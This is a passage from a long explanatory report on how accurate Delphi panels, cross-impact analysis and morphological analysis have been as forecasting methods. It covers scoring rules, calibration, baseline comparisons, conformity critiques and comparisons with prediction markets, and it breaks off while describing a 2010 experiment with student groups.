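# The forecasting track record of Delphi panels, cross-impact analysis and morphological analysis, and their use for AI risk and timelines

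## What are these methods, and what would count as a good track record?

Delphi panels, cross-impact analysis and morphological analysis are structured ways of getting forecasts or scenarios from groups of experts. Planners use them when they have too little data for a statistical model and don't want to rely on one adviser or on whoever talks most in a committee. The methods date from the 1940s to the 1960s, and companies, armed forces and governments have since applied them to subjects as different as the steel industry and air traffic in Paris. Researchers now ask experts similar questions about when AI systems will reach some level of ability (the experts' "timelines") and how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. How much weight the answers deserve depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts of the same kind were.

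### What goes in and what comes out

A Delphi panel is a survey in which anonymous experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. The name comes from Project Delphi, a study that the US Air Force sponsored at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, from the early 1950s. Its first panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) recounts that the panel had to take the part of a Soviet planner, choose industrial targets in the United States and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. The alternative was a computer model that was almost too big for the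 machines of the day and whose results would have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet policy. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. But *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) said that organisers make no particular attempt at unanimity; they report the median answer and expect a spread of opinion to remain in the final round. When a panel is forecasting, its output is a date, a quantity or a probability.

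A panel that forecasts ten events one at a time can easily neglect what each would do to the others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to bring those effects in. The first version was a game, which Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes: Kaiser Aluminum gave away thousands of copies for its centenary. Each card carried one future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to find how far it raised or lowered the chances of other events. In the working method, experts supply an initial probability for each event and then a conditional one for each pair: if event *m* happens, what is the new probability of event *n*? A computer plays the game many times and counts how often each event occurs, which yields adjusted probabilities for the same list of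 events. (A later form, cross-impact balances, does without probabilities and searches for self-consistent combinations, so its output is closer to that of morphological analysis.)

Morphological analysis is older than Delphi and cross-impact analysis. Fritz Zwicky, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, developed it from the 1940s for problems with many dimensions that can't be usefully measured. He applied it to classifying astronomical objects, to jet and rocket engines, and to the law of space travel. Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, describes the steps. A group lists the dimensions of a problem and the possible values of each, then checks whether each pair of values from different dimensions can coexist. It discards every combination that contains an impossible pair. Six dimensions with six values each make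 46,656 combinations, and the check can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical analysis. The result is a set of possible combinations without probabilities.

These differences in output determine how each method can be checked. If a Delphi panel gives an event an 80% chance of happening by 1990, anyone can check in 1991 whether it happened. The adjusted probabilities from a cross-impact study can be checked the same way, but the more important test is whether they are more accurate than the initial probabilities. If they aren't, the matrix has added labour without improving accuracy. The method assumes that experts judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, at least in some applications, and Gordon calls this assumption "unproved".

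Cross-impact studies also produce what-if results, which are harder to check because nobody can score them unless the assumed event happens. In an illustration about the chemical industry, Gordon treats greater government intervention in innovation as certain and reruns the matrix, which raises the probability of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 29%.

Morphological analysis is even harder to judge, because a set of possibilities can only be wrong by leaving something out. Suppose the analysts keep a tenth of the combinations and one of those comes true. If all the combinations were equally likely, a random tenth would have included the real outcome one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence that the method works. If they keep nine tenths, it is almost no evidence. The result is informative when the real outcome is a combination that the analysts ruled out,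 or one that their list of dimensions could not express.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only once its question *resolves*, meaning that the answer becomes known by a rule fixed in advance. Setting that rule takes care. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) reports that he counted a tornado forecast as correct only if one or more funnel-shaped clouds passed clearly within the district during the hours of the forecast. Even with this rule, some tornadoes may have gone unrecorded, because Finley admitted that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. Forecasts about society or technology often lack such a rule. Readers could disagree, for example, about whether "Computers will be widely used in teaching" has come true.

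Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, lists scores published in 2024 for ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions. The general public scored 0.121, and forecasters with proven records scored 0.096. Scores can be compared only on the same questions, because an easy set lowers everyone's score.

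The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so the original runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double today's figures. Brier's worry was that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and learn to play it. Squaring the gap removes the incentive. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*, the score to expect is

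p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% expects a score of 0.16. Rounding up to certainty raises that to 0.20.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain fell 7% of the time when forecasters gave it a probability under 20%, which matches those forecasts, but only half the time when they gave it 80% or more.

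Good calibration is not enough, though. Take 100 questions of which 30 turn out "yes". One forecaster answers 30% to all of them, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.21. Another divides the questions into fifty at 10%, of which five happen, and fifty at 50%, of which twenty-five happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.17, having told likely cases from unlikely ones. Statisticians call this second ability "resolution" (an unlucky choice of word, since it has nothing to do with a question resolving), and they split the Brier score accordingly:

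Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

where the last term depends only on how often the events happened, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Many Delphi panels gave dates instead of probabilities, but their calibration can still be checked. In its 1964 long-range study, RAND asked panelists for the year by which each development had a 50% chance of having occurred. If the panel was well calibrated, about half the developments in a large batch should have occurred by the years named. If only a fifth did, the panel expected them too soon, though a single late development is very weak evidence of this.

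### Compared with what?

Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, since tornadoes occurred on only 51 of them. Finley had forecast 28 of those, along with 72 that never came. This showed some skill, because always predicting "no tornado" would have caught none, but the percentage correct doesn't reflect it. The percentage of a Delphi study's forecasts that came true has the same defect. A figure of 60% could be good or bad, depending on how well a simple method would have done.

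Meteorologists therefore define skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that needs no insight, according to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. In a small example from Brier's paper, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.095 on today's scale. Forecasting 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.21, so the forecasters removed a little over half of the error. Ten forecasts are too few to rule out luck, but this is the right kind of comparison.

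For expert panels, six such comparisons matter, and they differ a good deal in how hard they are to beat.

The most relevant comparison for Delphi is with the plain average of separate judgements. Researchers use the term *statistical group* for people who answer without any contact with each other and whose answers are then averaged. Averaging alone cancels some individual error, so a Delphi panel can beat its typical member even if the feedback and extra rounds add nothing. To justify those steps, the panel has to beat a statistical group of comparable people.

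A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past cases. It takes little work to use and often forecasts well, but somebody has to choose the class, and for an event with no precedent two sensible people may choose classes with very different rates. Two other simple rules are "no change", which forecasts that things will stay as they are, and *trend extrapolation*, which continues a measured trend. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in which 169 participants answered questions on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved. The individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat "no change"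 and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The choice of questions can therefore make a crude rule look better than it is, as it did with Finley, and a fair test needs some questions on which the world did change.

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Where a busy market exists, it is hard to beat. Its prices tend to be close to calibrated, and *Foresight Arena* estimates that a good forecaster could hope to improve on them by only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points.

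A *superforecaster* is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a competition that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015, with about 100 to 150 questions a year. The organisers picked superforecasters on their first-year results. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which analyses the second year, notes that this made their later forecasts likely, but not certain, to be good. Some people in any large group will have a good record by luck, and only questions asked after the selection can distinguish them from skilled forecasters. Likewise, ten famous Delphi forecasts picked because they came true are no evidence that the method is accurate. A claim of accuracy needs the whole set of forecasts, written down beforehand, with rules for resolving them and a competing method's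 forecasts on the same questions.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Many defenders of these methods would say that they shouldn't be judged by scoring their forecasts. Linstone and Turoff list uses for Delphi that involve no forecast, such as setting out the arguments for and against a policy, and they describe its design and use as "more of an art than a science". Dalkey thought that one of the most valuable by-products of a Delphi exercise on strategic bombing was the skeleton of a model, which researchers later worked out in detail. Gordon counts what participants learn while filling in the matrix among the main benefits of cross-impact analysis. Ritchey claims that morphological analysis leaves a written record of how the group reached its scenarios and shows early on when a concept is too vague to compare with anything. Even Sackman, a fierce critic of Delphi who judged the conventional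 method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), allowed that it might have value as an informal aid to thinking.

Accuracy and usefulness also differ in weather forecasting. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but nearly useless, as the Joint Working Group remarks, while a model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly and may still help the person writing the public forecast. An inaccurate panel could likewise be worth convening, but its usefulness needs its own evidence. Claims of usefulness are easier to make carelessly than claims of accuracy, because participants who have spent two days on an exercise will usually say they learned something, even if they might have learned as much from an ordinary meeting.

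To test the claim that a method turns up possibilities people would otherwise overlook, researchers would need to give the same problem to similar experts with and without the method and compare their lists. They would also need to check whether the additional items later happened or altered a decision, since anyone can lengthen a list. If the benefit is supposed to be a record of reasons, an outsider should be able to find, years later, which assumption failed. If a panel's disagreement is supposed to warn the reader, the median should be least accurate on the questions where the experts disagreed most. Evidence of this sort was missing at the start. Dalkey knew of no case by 1967 in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision, so he could not compare it with ordinary advice.

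## How does a Delphi panel work, and does it beat simple averaging in controlled tests?

Unlike a plain average of separate judgements, a Delphi panel uses repeated rounds and feedback. Delphi was more accurate in most experiments that compared the two, but the gain was small in the best-documented series of tests. Part of the gain probably comes from people reconsidering their answers, which they could do without a panel.

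### From the first questionnaire to the final median

The organisers begin by choosing the panel. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, list recommended sizes from 5–20 people in one source to 15–60 in another, and find hardly any evidence behind them. Actual panels have ranged from fewer than 10 members to more than 100. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe the members as "hand-picked", and such a panel may well lean a different way from its field as a whole. Sackman suspected that organisers often just invited colleagues and acquaintances, since that is the quickest way to fill a panel.

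In the first round, each member fills in a questionnaire alone. If the question is when a fusion plant will first sell electricity, each member names a year. Some organisers also ask members for a range, their reasons, or a rating of their own competence on that question.

A facilitator collects the answers and sends back a summary, usually the median and the two quartiles (the years that mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers). If the median is 2045 and the quartiles are 2038 and 2060, a member who wrote 2085 can see how far their answer is from the others. In many panels, members whose answers fall outside the quartiles then have to explain them in writing. The facilitator edits their reasons and passes them to everyone, still without names.

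Members then answer again, and the cycle repeats until the answers have mostly stopped changing or the panel completes a preset number of rounds, typically two to four. The group's forecast is the median or mean of the final answers. Most organisers weight everyone equally, though some give more weight to members whose accuracy they have measured.

*The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) explains this design as a response to three problems with committees. Delphi uses questionnaires because the person who talks most sways the group, and how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. The facilitator passes on only a summary because much of what people say in a meeting serves their own interests and has no bearing on the problem. Delphi does not require agreement because people tend to give way to a majority.

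One common variant, the *real-time Delphi*, has no rounds. Members post answers online, see the ones already there and revise their own whenever they like. This saves a lot of waiting, but early posters may have more influence than later ones, and Bolger and colleagues suggest an experiment to test this.

In the *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert researches the question and writes down a private estimate. The group then discusses it, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average those. The experts don't have to reach a consensus. Talking directly lets them clear up a misread question or challenge evidence faster than they could through a facilitator, but it also lets loud talkers sway the group, which Delphi's inventors wanted to prevent.

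### Why agreement is not accuracy

Reports on Delphi studies often present a narrowing range of answers as the sign that the method has worked. A little algebra shows why it need not be. Call the true value *T*, the members' estimates *x* and their mean *m*. Each member's error, *x* − *T*, is the sum of (*x* − *m*) and (*m* − *T*). Square that and average it over the panel. The cross term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero, and the rest rearranges to

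squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. The variance is never negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the members' average. A statistical group gets this benefit too.

Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 40. The table shows their first answers and three possible outcomes of the second round.

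| What happens | Estimates | Mean | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 30, 50, 60, 80 | 48 | 520 | 456 | 64 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 34, 39, 49, 54, 64 | 48 | 178 | 114 | 64 |
| The two most accurate members stay put, the others move halfway | 34, 30, 50, 54, 64 | 46.4 | 201.6 | 160.6 | 41.0 |
| The least accurate member stays put, the others move halfway | 34, 39, 49, 54, 80 | 51.2 | 382.8 | 257.4 | 125.4 |

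If five experts give estimates between 20 and 80 with a mean of 48, and each then moves halfway to the mean, the spread halves to between 34 and 64 but the mean stays at 48. Someone who reads only the final round will probably have more trust in the 48 without good reason.

Scoring panellists one by one can also mislead researchers. The members' average squared error fell from 520 to 178, which would count as a large improvement, but the panel's forecast is as wrong as it was before.

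The mean can improve only if people move by different amounts. If the accurate members keep their estimates while the others move towards the middle, the mean moves towards the accurate members. Researchers call this the "theory of errors", and it is the main explanation for why Delphi should work. It depends on people who know more changing their estimates less, which isn't guaranteed. If the member who wrote 80 moves least, the squared error nearly doubles.

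(The median behaves a little differently. It is 49 or 50 in every row of the table, because it shifts only when the person in the middle moves or when somebody crosses to the other side. That protects it from a stubborn outlier, and also makes it slow to benefit when people change their minds.)

Shared mistakes are a separate problem. Yaniv et al. (2012) treat an estimate as the truth plus a random error and a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random error but leaves any bias the panellists share. Feedback can't remove that bias either if it consists only of the centre of the same biased answers. Sackman describes a Delphi on the 1952 US presidential election in which seven panellists converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner, but Stevenson lost heavily to Eisenhower.

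One likely source of shared bias is wishful thinking. Sackman cites a Delphi on multinational computer systems in which most of the 56 panellists worked in that field. Its organisers admitted that the panel was probably biased towards promoting the field's importance. If every panellist has the same stake in a technology, even the sceptics may be too optimistic, and no forecast in the summary will look like an outlier.

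### Dalkey's students

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND ran an unusually large test of the method. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Groups ranged from 11 to 30 people, and the team collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. The students had to guess, and their guesses at a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Between rounds they saw their group's median and quartiles.

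Dalkey reported how the median changed on 220 questions. It became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed, it improved about 64% of the time, and none of the eleven groups had more medians get worse than improve, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Still, Dalkey did not find the improvement "particularly impressive", since the students' answers had converged much more than they had improved.

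To find the source of the gain, Dalkey then divided the students, question by question, into "holdouts", who kept their answer, and "swingers", who changed it. As the theory of errors requires, the holdouts' first answers tended to be closer to the truth, and the swingers mostly moved towards the median, moving more the further from it they had started.

The pull of the median did not account for everything. If swingers only moved toward the median, the group's mean would move toward the holdouts' mean but never past it, so holdouts who were more accurate than the group should have stayed more accurate. But the number of questions on which the whole group beat its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. Dalkey also found that, among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Some extra knowledge was apparently entering the second answers, though Dalkey could not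 say how. Its effect was much weaker than the pull of the median.

On average, the error of the first-round median rose roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers. But the correlation was only 0.26, so the spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question. It became even less reliable after feedback, because the spread shrank more than the error did. A narrow range in a final round therefore deserves less trust than an equally narrow range in a first round, and a panel's first-round answers are a better guide to how uncertain it was.

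Sharing written reasons, which many people regard as central to the method, did not visibly improve accuracy. In one experiment, a group that received edited reasons along with the medians was no more accurate than a control group that saw only the medians. In another, which had no control group, accuracy peaked in the second round and declined once reasons began to circulate. Both tests were small, with twenty questions each. Students who had never thought about a topic such as telephones in Africa were also unlikely to have persuasive reasons to share.

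Discussion did not help much either. Ten graduate students answered some questions by questionnaire and others in face-to-face groups of five. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the group's answer on 7, which could be chance. In a second experiment, 23 people received the usual feedback, which improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered again, after which 9 medians improved and 8 got worse. These results do not support the discussion step in the IDEA protocol, but students discussing almanac questions are a poor stand-in for experts who have each read different evidence.

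### Sixteen comparisons

By the end of the century there were enough experiments to count. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed them and found that Delphi had beaten statistical groups in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary groups that met and talked, it won 5, lost 1 and tied 2. They found no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured procedures. (These include prediction markets, which Graefe and Armstrong later tested against Delphi.)

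If Delphi and plain averaging were equally good, and each decided study were a fair coin toss, Delphi would win 12 or more out of 14 less than 1% of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain its 12-to-2 record. The other comparison, with 5 wins out of 6, is much weaker evidence, because a result at least that good would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Both calculations generously assume that the studies were independent and that researchers published their failures as readily as their successes.

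A count of wins also leaves out how large they were. A result like Dalkey's, with 89 medians better and 51 worse, would count as one win, and so would an experiment in which Delphi halved the error. An organiser deciding whether three rounds with busy experts are worth the trouble needs to know the size of the improvement, which the 12-to-2 tally doesn't show. It is also hard to find out when the method works best. The editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), which accompanied the review, says that validation studies are too few and often fail to describe the relevant conditions.

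Any experiment built like Dalkey's, in which each group serves as its own control, has a more basic problem. The median of the first round is treated as the statistical group's answer, and the median of the last round as the Delphi answer. Between the two, the students saw the feedback, but they also answered the question a second time, and that alone may explain any improvement.

Rowe and Wright (1996) had already separated these two explanations in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*. They asked people to forecast economic and political events twice, under three conditions that differed in the feedback given, including one with no feedback. Accuracy rose in all three. Anyone can therefore get some of Delphi's advantage over a one-off survey by asking the same people twice and averaging the second answers, with no facilitator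 and no summary.

Rowe and Wright thought that different processes produced similar gains across conditions, and that their results on the whole supported the theory of errors. They also recorded how confident people were, how expert they considered themselves, and how much they wanted each outcome to happen. Some of these measures were more useful than others for choosing panel members.

Feedback does seem to improve accuracy beyond the effect of a second look. In a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), summarised in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), people who received feedback, whether statistics or arguments, became more accurate than people who received none. This differs from Dalkey's result on reasons, and differences in the questions and the quality of the arguments may well explain why.

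Participants describe both effects. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) examined why people in medical Delphi surveys changed their scores. It found that time to reflect mattered, as did seeing other people's scores and imagining their point of view. Those surveys sought consensus on what medical research should measure, so there was no right answer to check the changes against.

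Most of this evidence comes from conditions unlike those in which organisations use Delphi. The subjects are typically students, and the questions typically have answers in a reference book. Some members of the group may partly remember the answer or know something closely related, but no one can remember the answer to a forecasting question, such as when fusion will become commercial. Dalkey thought that short-range predictions behaved much like almanac questions in spread, convergence and relative accuracy, but wanted better-controlled exercises to confirm it.

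*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* tested Delphi in a more realistic setting than other experiments, with established work groups making real sales forecasts in four tasks. Delphi beat the average of the members' earlier separate forecasts, which were biased, and its largest gain came in the first round. Every other technique tested also beat that average, including open discussion until consensus and using the forecast of the member the group thought most accurate. This fits the finding in Rowe and Wright's review that Delphi has no clear advantage over other organised ways of pooling judgement.

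The laboratory versions of Delphi are also simpler than the original. *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* (1991) argues that they don't control how expert the panellists are relative to one another, and Rowe and Wright repeat the point. This matters because, according to the theory of errors, Delphi improves estimates when less informed panellists move towards well-informed holdouts. A group of students who all know equally little about a subject may have no such holdouts. Rowe and Wright think that a Delphi run to the full specification could do better than the experiments suggest.

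They may be right, but their argument depends on some members of real panels knowing more than others about the question. That is plausible for next year's sales, but the experts may all be equally ignorant about events decades away, as the students were about telephones.

### Is the agreement just conformity?

Sackman attacked Delphi while the method was spreading fast. Besides criticizing sloppy questionnaires, he argued that the feedback works by showing people the "correct" answer, and that the resulting consensus is mostly conformity.

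Sackman compared Delphi panels to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a completely dark room with a single fixed point of light, which seems to move because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who were alone gave very different estimates of how far it moved. When they heard one another's estimates, their own settled near a common figure within three or four sessions. Sackman noted that Delphi panels also usually converge in three or four rounds.

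In a related 1938 study, McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. Among people given no information, the middle half of the answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. People who received the true figures for past years mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000. When McGregor gave the uninformed group figures that were five times too high, their answers clustered between 160,000 and 180,000, so they agreed closely but were wrong by a factor of about five.

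Sackman also doubted that panellists gave the questions much thought. As a panellist in a study for Bell Canada, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. According to the instructions, the questionnaire would take no more than an hour. Someone who answers that quickly has little reason to stick to an answer after seeing the group's median. Holding out may also mean another tedious round for everyone, so even convinced dissenters have a reason to give in.

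Woudenberg reviewed quantitative uses of Delphi in 1991. He found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of using judgement, and concluded that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. In *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996), Hader still listed among the main criticisms of the method that it had been poorly evaluated.

These criticisms are partly right. Dalkey's data had already shown that answers converge more than their accuracy warrants. Bolger and Wright, who are sympathetic to the method, agree in *Improving the Delphi process* that anonymity does not remove the pressure towards consensus. They add that a panellist's confidence may signal status and be a poor guide to knowledge.

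Conformity does not fully explain how Delphi works, though. If people only followed the median, the median would not tend to move towards the truth, but in Dalkey's experiments it did. Sherif's subjects also had no relevant knowledge to use, since the light was not moving. When some panel members do know something, they can keep to their estimates, and the others may be sensible to follow them. McGregor's subjects were trusting what looked like official statistics, which is usually a good idea and is different from giving in to one's peers.

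Sackman's analogy is strongest when nobody knows anything useful about the question, which is true of a fair number of the long-range questions put to panels.

Sackman was also right about the comparisons with ordinary meetings. In a dissertation that Delphi's supporters often cited, Campbell (1966) had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them and the ordinary groups on 2. But the ordinary groups had no leader and had to work through the indicators on a fixed timetable, and in Dalkey's face-to-face groups the leader was chosen at random. Few competent organisations would run a meeting like that. Campbell also did not compare either method with a simple continuation of the trend, although past quarterly figures were available. When Farquhar (1970) compared Delphi with a face-to-face group on the complex task of estimating the work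 needed for a piece of software, the face-to-face group did substantially better. There is therefore little evidence that Delphi beats a well-run meeting, and the 5 to 1 count in its favour over ordinary groups in Rowe and Wright's review deserves little weight. The 12 to 2 count in its favour over plain averaging doesn't have this weakness, because averaging doesn't involve a meeting that could be badly run.

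More recent experiments have found mixed results on how easily people conform. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence among people who saw only an anonymous summary of the others' answers, even on purely logical questions. Whether the group reached the right answer depended heavily on how tricky the question was, which means roughly how likely people were to be confident and wrong. Tricky questions correspond to the last row of the table above, where the person who is most wrong keeps their answer and the others move toward it.

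Bolger and colleagues found far less movement. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, had them give a reason for each answer, and then showed them between 6 and 18 other people's answers and reasons. In every case, two thirds of those answers contradicted the participant's own. Even so, people changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. The changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve overall.

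This result is less damaging to Delphi than it looks. Most people had started out right on eight of the ten questions, so a genuine summary would usually have shown a majority for the correct answer. The experimenters instead always showed participants a majority against their own answer, which steered everyone who was right towards the wrong one. Under those conditions, it is respectable that about as many people switched to the right answer as switched away from it. Since fewer people had started out wrong, they must also have changed their minds at a higher rate than those who started out right, as the theory of errors predicts.

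Bolger and colleagues found no significant effect of group size or variety in the reasons on accuracy. Their artificial groups do avoid the need for large numbers of participants, which had weakened older work. They calculate that comparing panels of five with panels of nine in the traditional way would require 840 participants. One of the two earlier studies of panel size had tested only one group of each size.

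Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be justified when the group is varied and minority views have some protection. An organiser can encourage this by recruiting from rival schools of thought and circulating the outliers' arguments in full. It may also help to leave the median out of the feedback. Dalkey suggested telling each person only where their estimate stood in the distribution (for example, higher than 90% of the group's), to give them a reason to reconsider but no target to aim for.

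### How far opinions move in a working survey

Japan has run large Delphi surveys on science and technology since 1971. For the tenth, in 2014, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) asked specialists when each of 932 possible developments, in fields from artificial intelligence to forestry, would become technically possible and when Japanese society would adopt it. The survey had two rounds, a month apart. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) describes what changed in the second round.

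Answers changed little between the two rounds. Among people who took part in both, 85% of the dates for technical feasibility and 82% of those for adoption stayed the same. When people revised a date, they moved towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. On other matters, such as how important a development was, they kept well over 90% of their answers.

These small revisions still changed the group results. Among the same respondents, the median date moved by more than a year on about a quarter of the topics, more often later than earlier. The interquartile range narrowed on 38% of topics for technical feasibility and on 48% for adoption. So respondents appeared to agree more on many topics where the median date hardly moved, much as in Dalkey's experiments. Whether the later dates were more accurate will become clear only as the forecast years pass.

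The survey also had a high dropout rate, a problem that laboratory experiments mostly avoid. Of the 4,309 people who answered the first round, only 1,933 answered the second, whereas earlier surveys in the series had kept more than 80%. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed. The two groups' median dates for technical feasibility differed by more than a year on about half the topics, roughly twice the number whose dates shifted in the second round. Much of that difference is noise, because each group had only about 30 people per topic, and it was statistically significant on only about a tenth of the topics. But the people who stayed did tend to name later dates. Dropout can therefore make a panel appear to have revised its forecasts when nobody has changed their answer, so comparisons between rounds should include only people who answered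 both.

NISTEP based its main analysis on the first-round answers because an earlier survey's summary of majority opinion had not reflected the comments of a small minority. A few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, these respondents had written comments suggesting that a breakthrough might come soon.

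## How do Delphi panels compare with prediction markets and forecasting tournaments?

Few researchers have compared Delphi panels, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments on the same questions, and those who did found only small differences in accuracy. Accuracy seems to depend more on who takes part and how the organisers combine their answers than on the choice of method. The choice does matter for questions that resolve late or never, because markets and tournaments, unlike Delphi panels, need outcomes.

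### Prices, weights and reasons

Suppose a contract pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit on average by buying below $70 or selling above $70. Buying pushes the price up, selling pushes it down, and trading dwindles when nobody disagrees with the price enough to bet against it.

In an order-book market, traders deal only with each other, so each trade needs a buyer and a seller who accept the same price. Small markets often use an automatic market maker instead, a program that will always trade at a quoted price. In a widely used design by the economist Robin Hanson, the price of "yes" in dollars is

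100 × e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where *Y* and *N* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far, and *b* determines how hard the price is to move. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe a market with *b* set at 250. Buying 100 "yes" shares there raised the price from $50 to almost $60. It also cost the buyer about $5,500 of the $10,000 in play money that each trader started with, so nobody could move prices far without risking a lot.

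In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities and can change them until the question resolves. The organisers score everyone and combine the current forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA competition, did more than take a plain average. It dropped older forecasts and gave more weight to people with better past scores. It then pushed the weighted average *p* away from 50% with the formula

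p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With *a* = 2, for example, 70% becomes 84%. This step is used because each person has only part of the evidence and so stays closer to 50% than the group should. If five people arrive at 70% for different reasons, those reasons together justify more than 70%, which isn't the case if all five have read the same article.

An ordinary Delphi lacks several of these features. Its forecast is fixed once the last round closes, while a market price or tournament forecast can change daily. A real-time Delphi can stay open, but Graefe (2009), in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, wonders what would keep panellists coming back. Traders and tournament forecasters can also win money or prestige by being right. A Delphi panellist who disagrees with the median gains little by holding out, whereas a trader can profit only by disagreeing with the price. People with a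 good record also gain influence, because tournaments give their forecasts more weight and markets leave them with more winnings to bet.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, list eight advantages of Delphi over prediction markets. They think the method "greatly under-utilized", and their list reads like advocacy, but several of the points are good. A Delphi needs only a few willing experts, while a market with so few traders gives them little reason to trade. Panellists write down their reasons, so a reader can check whether a forecast rests on evidence or on a misunderstanding. A Delphi can ask questions that never resolve, because there are no bets to settle. It is also easier to keep confidential, and it avoids bets that the public may find repugnant. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a market on events such as terrorist attacks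 and regime changes in the Middle East, and the project was cancelled the day after it was announced.

Tournaments fall between Delphi panels and prediction markets. Forecasters can explain their forecasts, and a small group is enough, but the organisers can't score anyone or calculate weights until some questions have resolved.

### Ten almanac questions

In 2007 Green and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether Delphi panels or prediction markets were more accurate. Two of them, Graefe and Armstrong, then ran an experiment, reported in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010). They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods. Nearly all the groups had four to six members.

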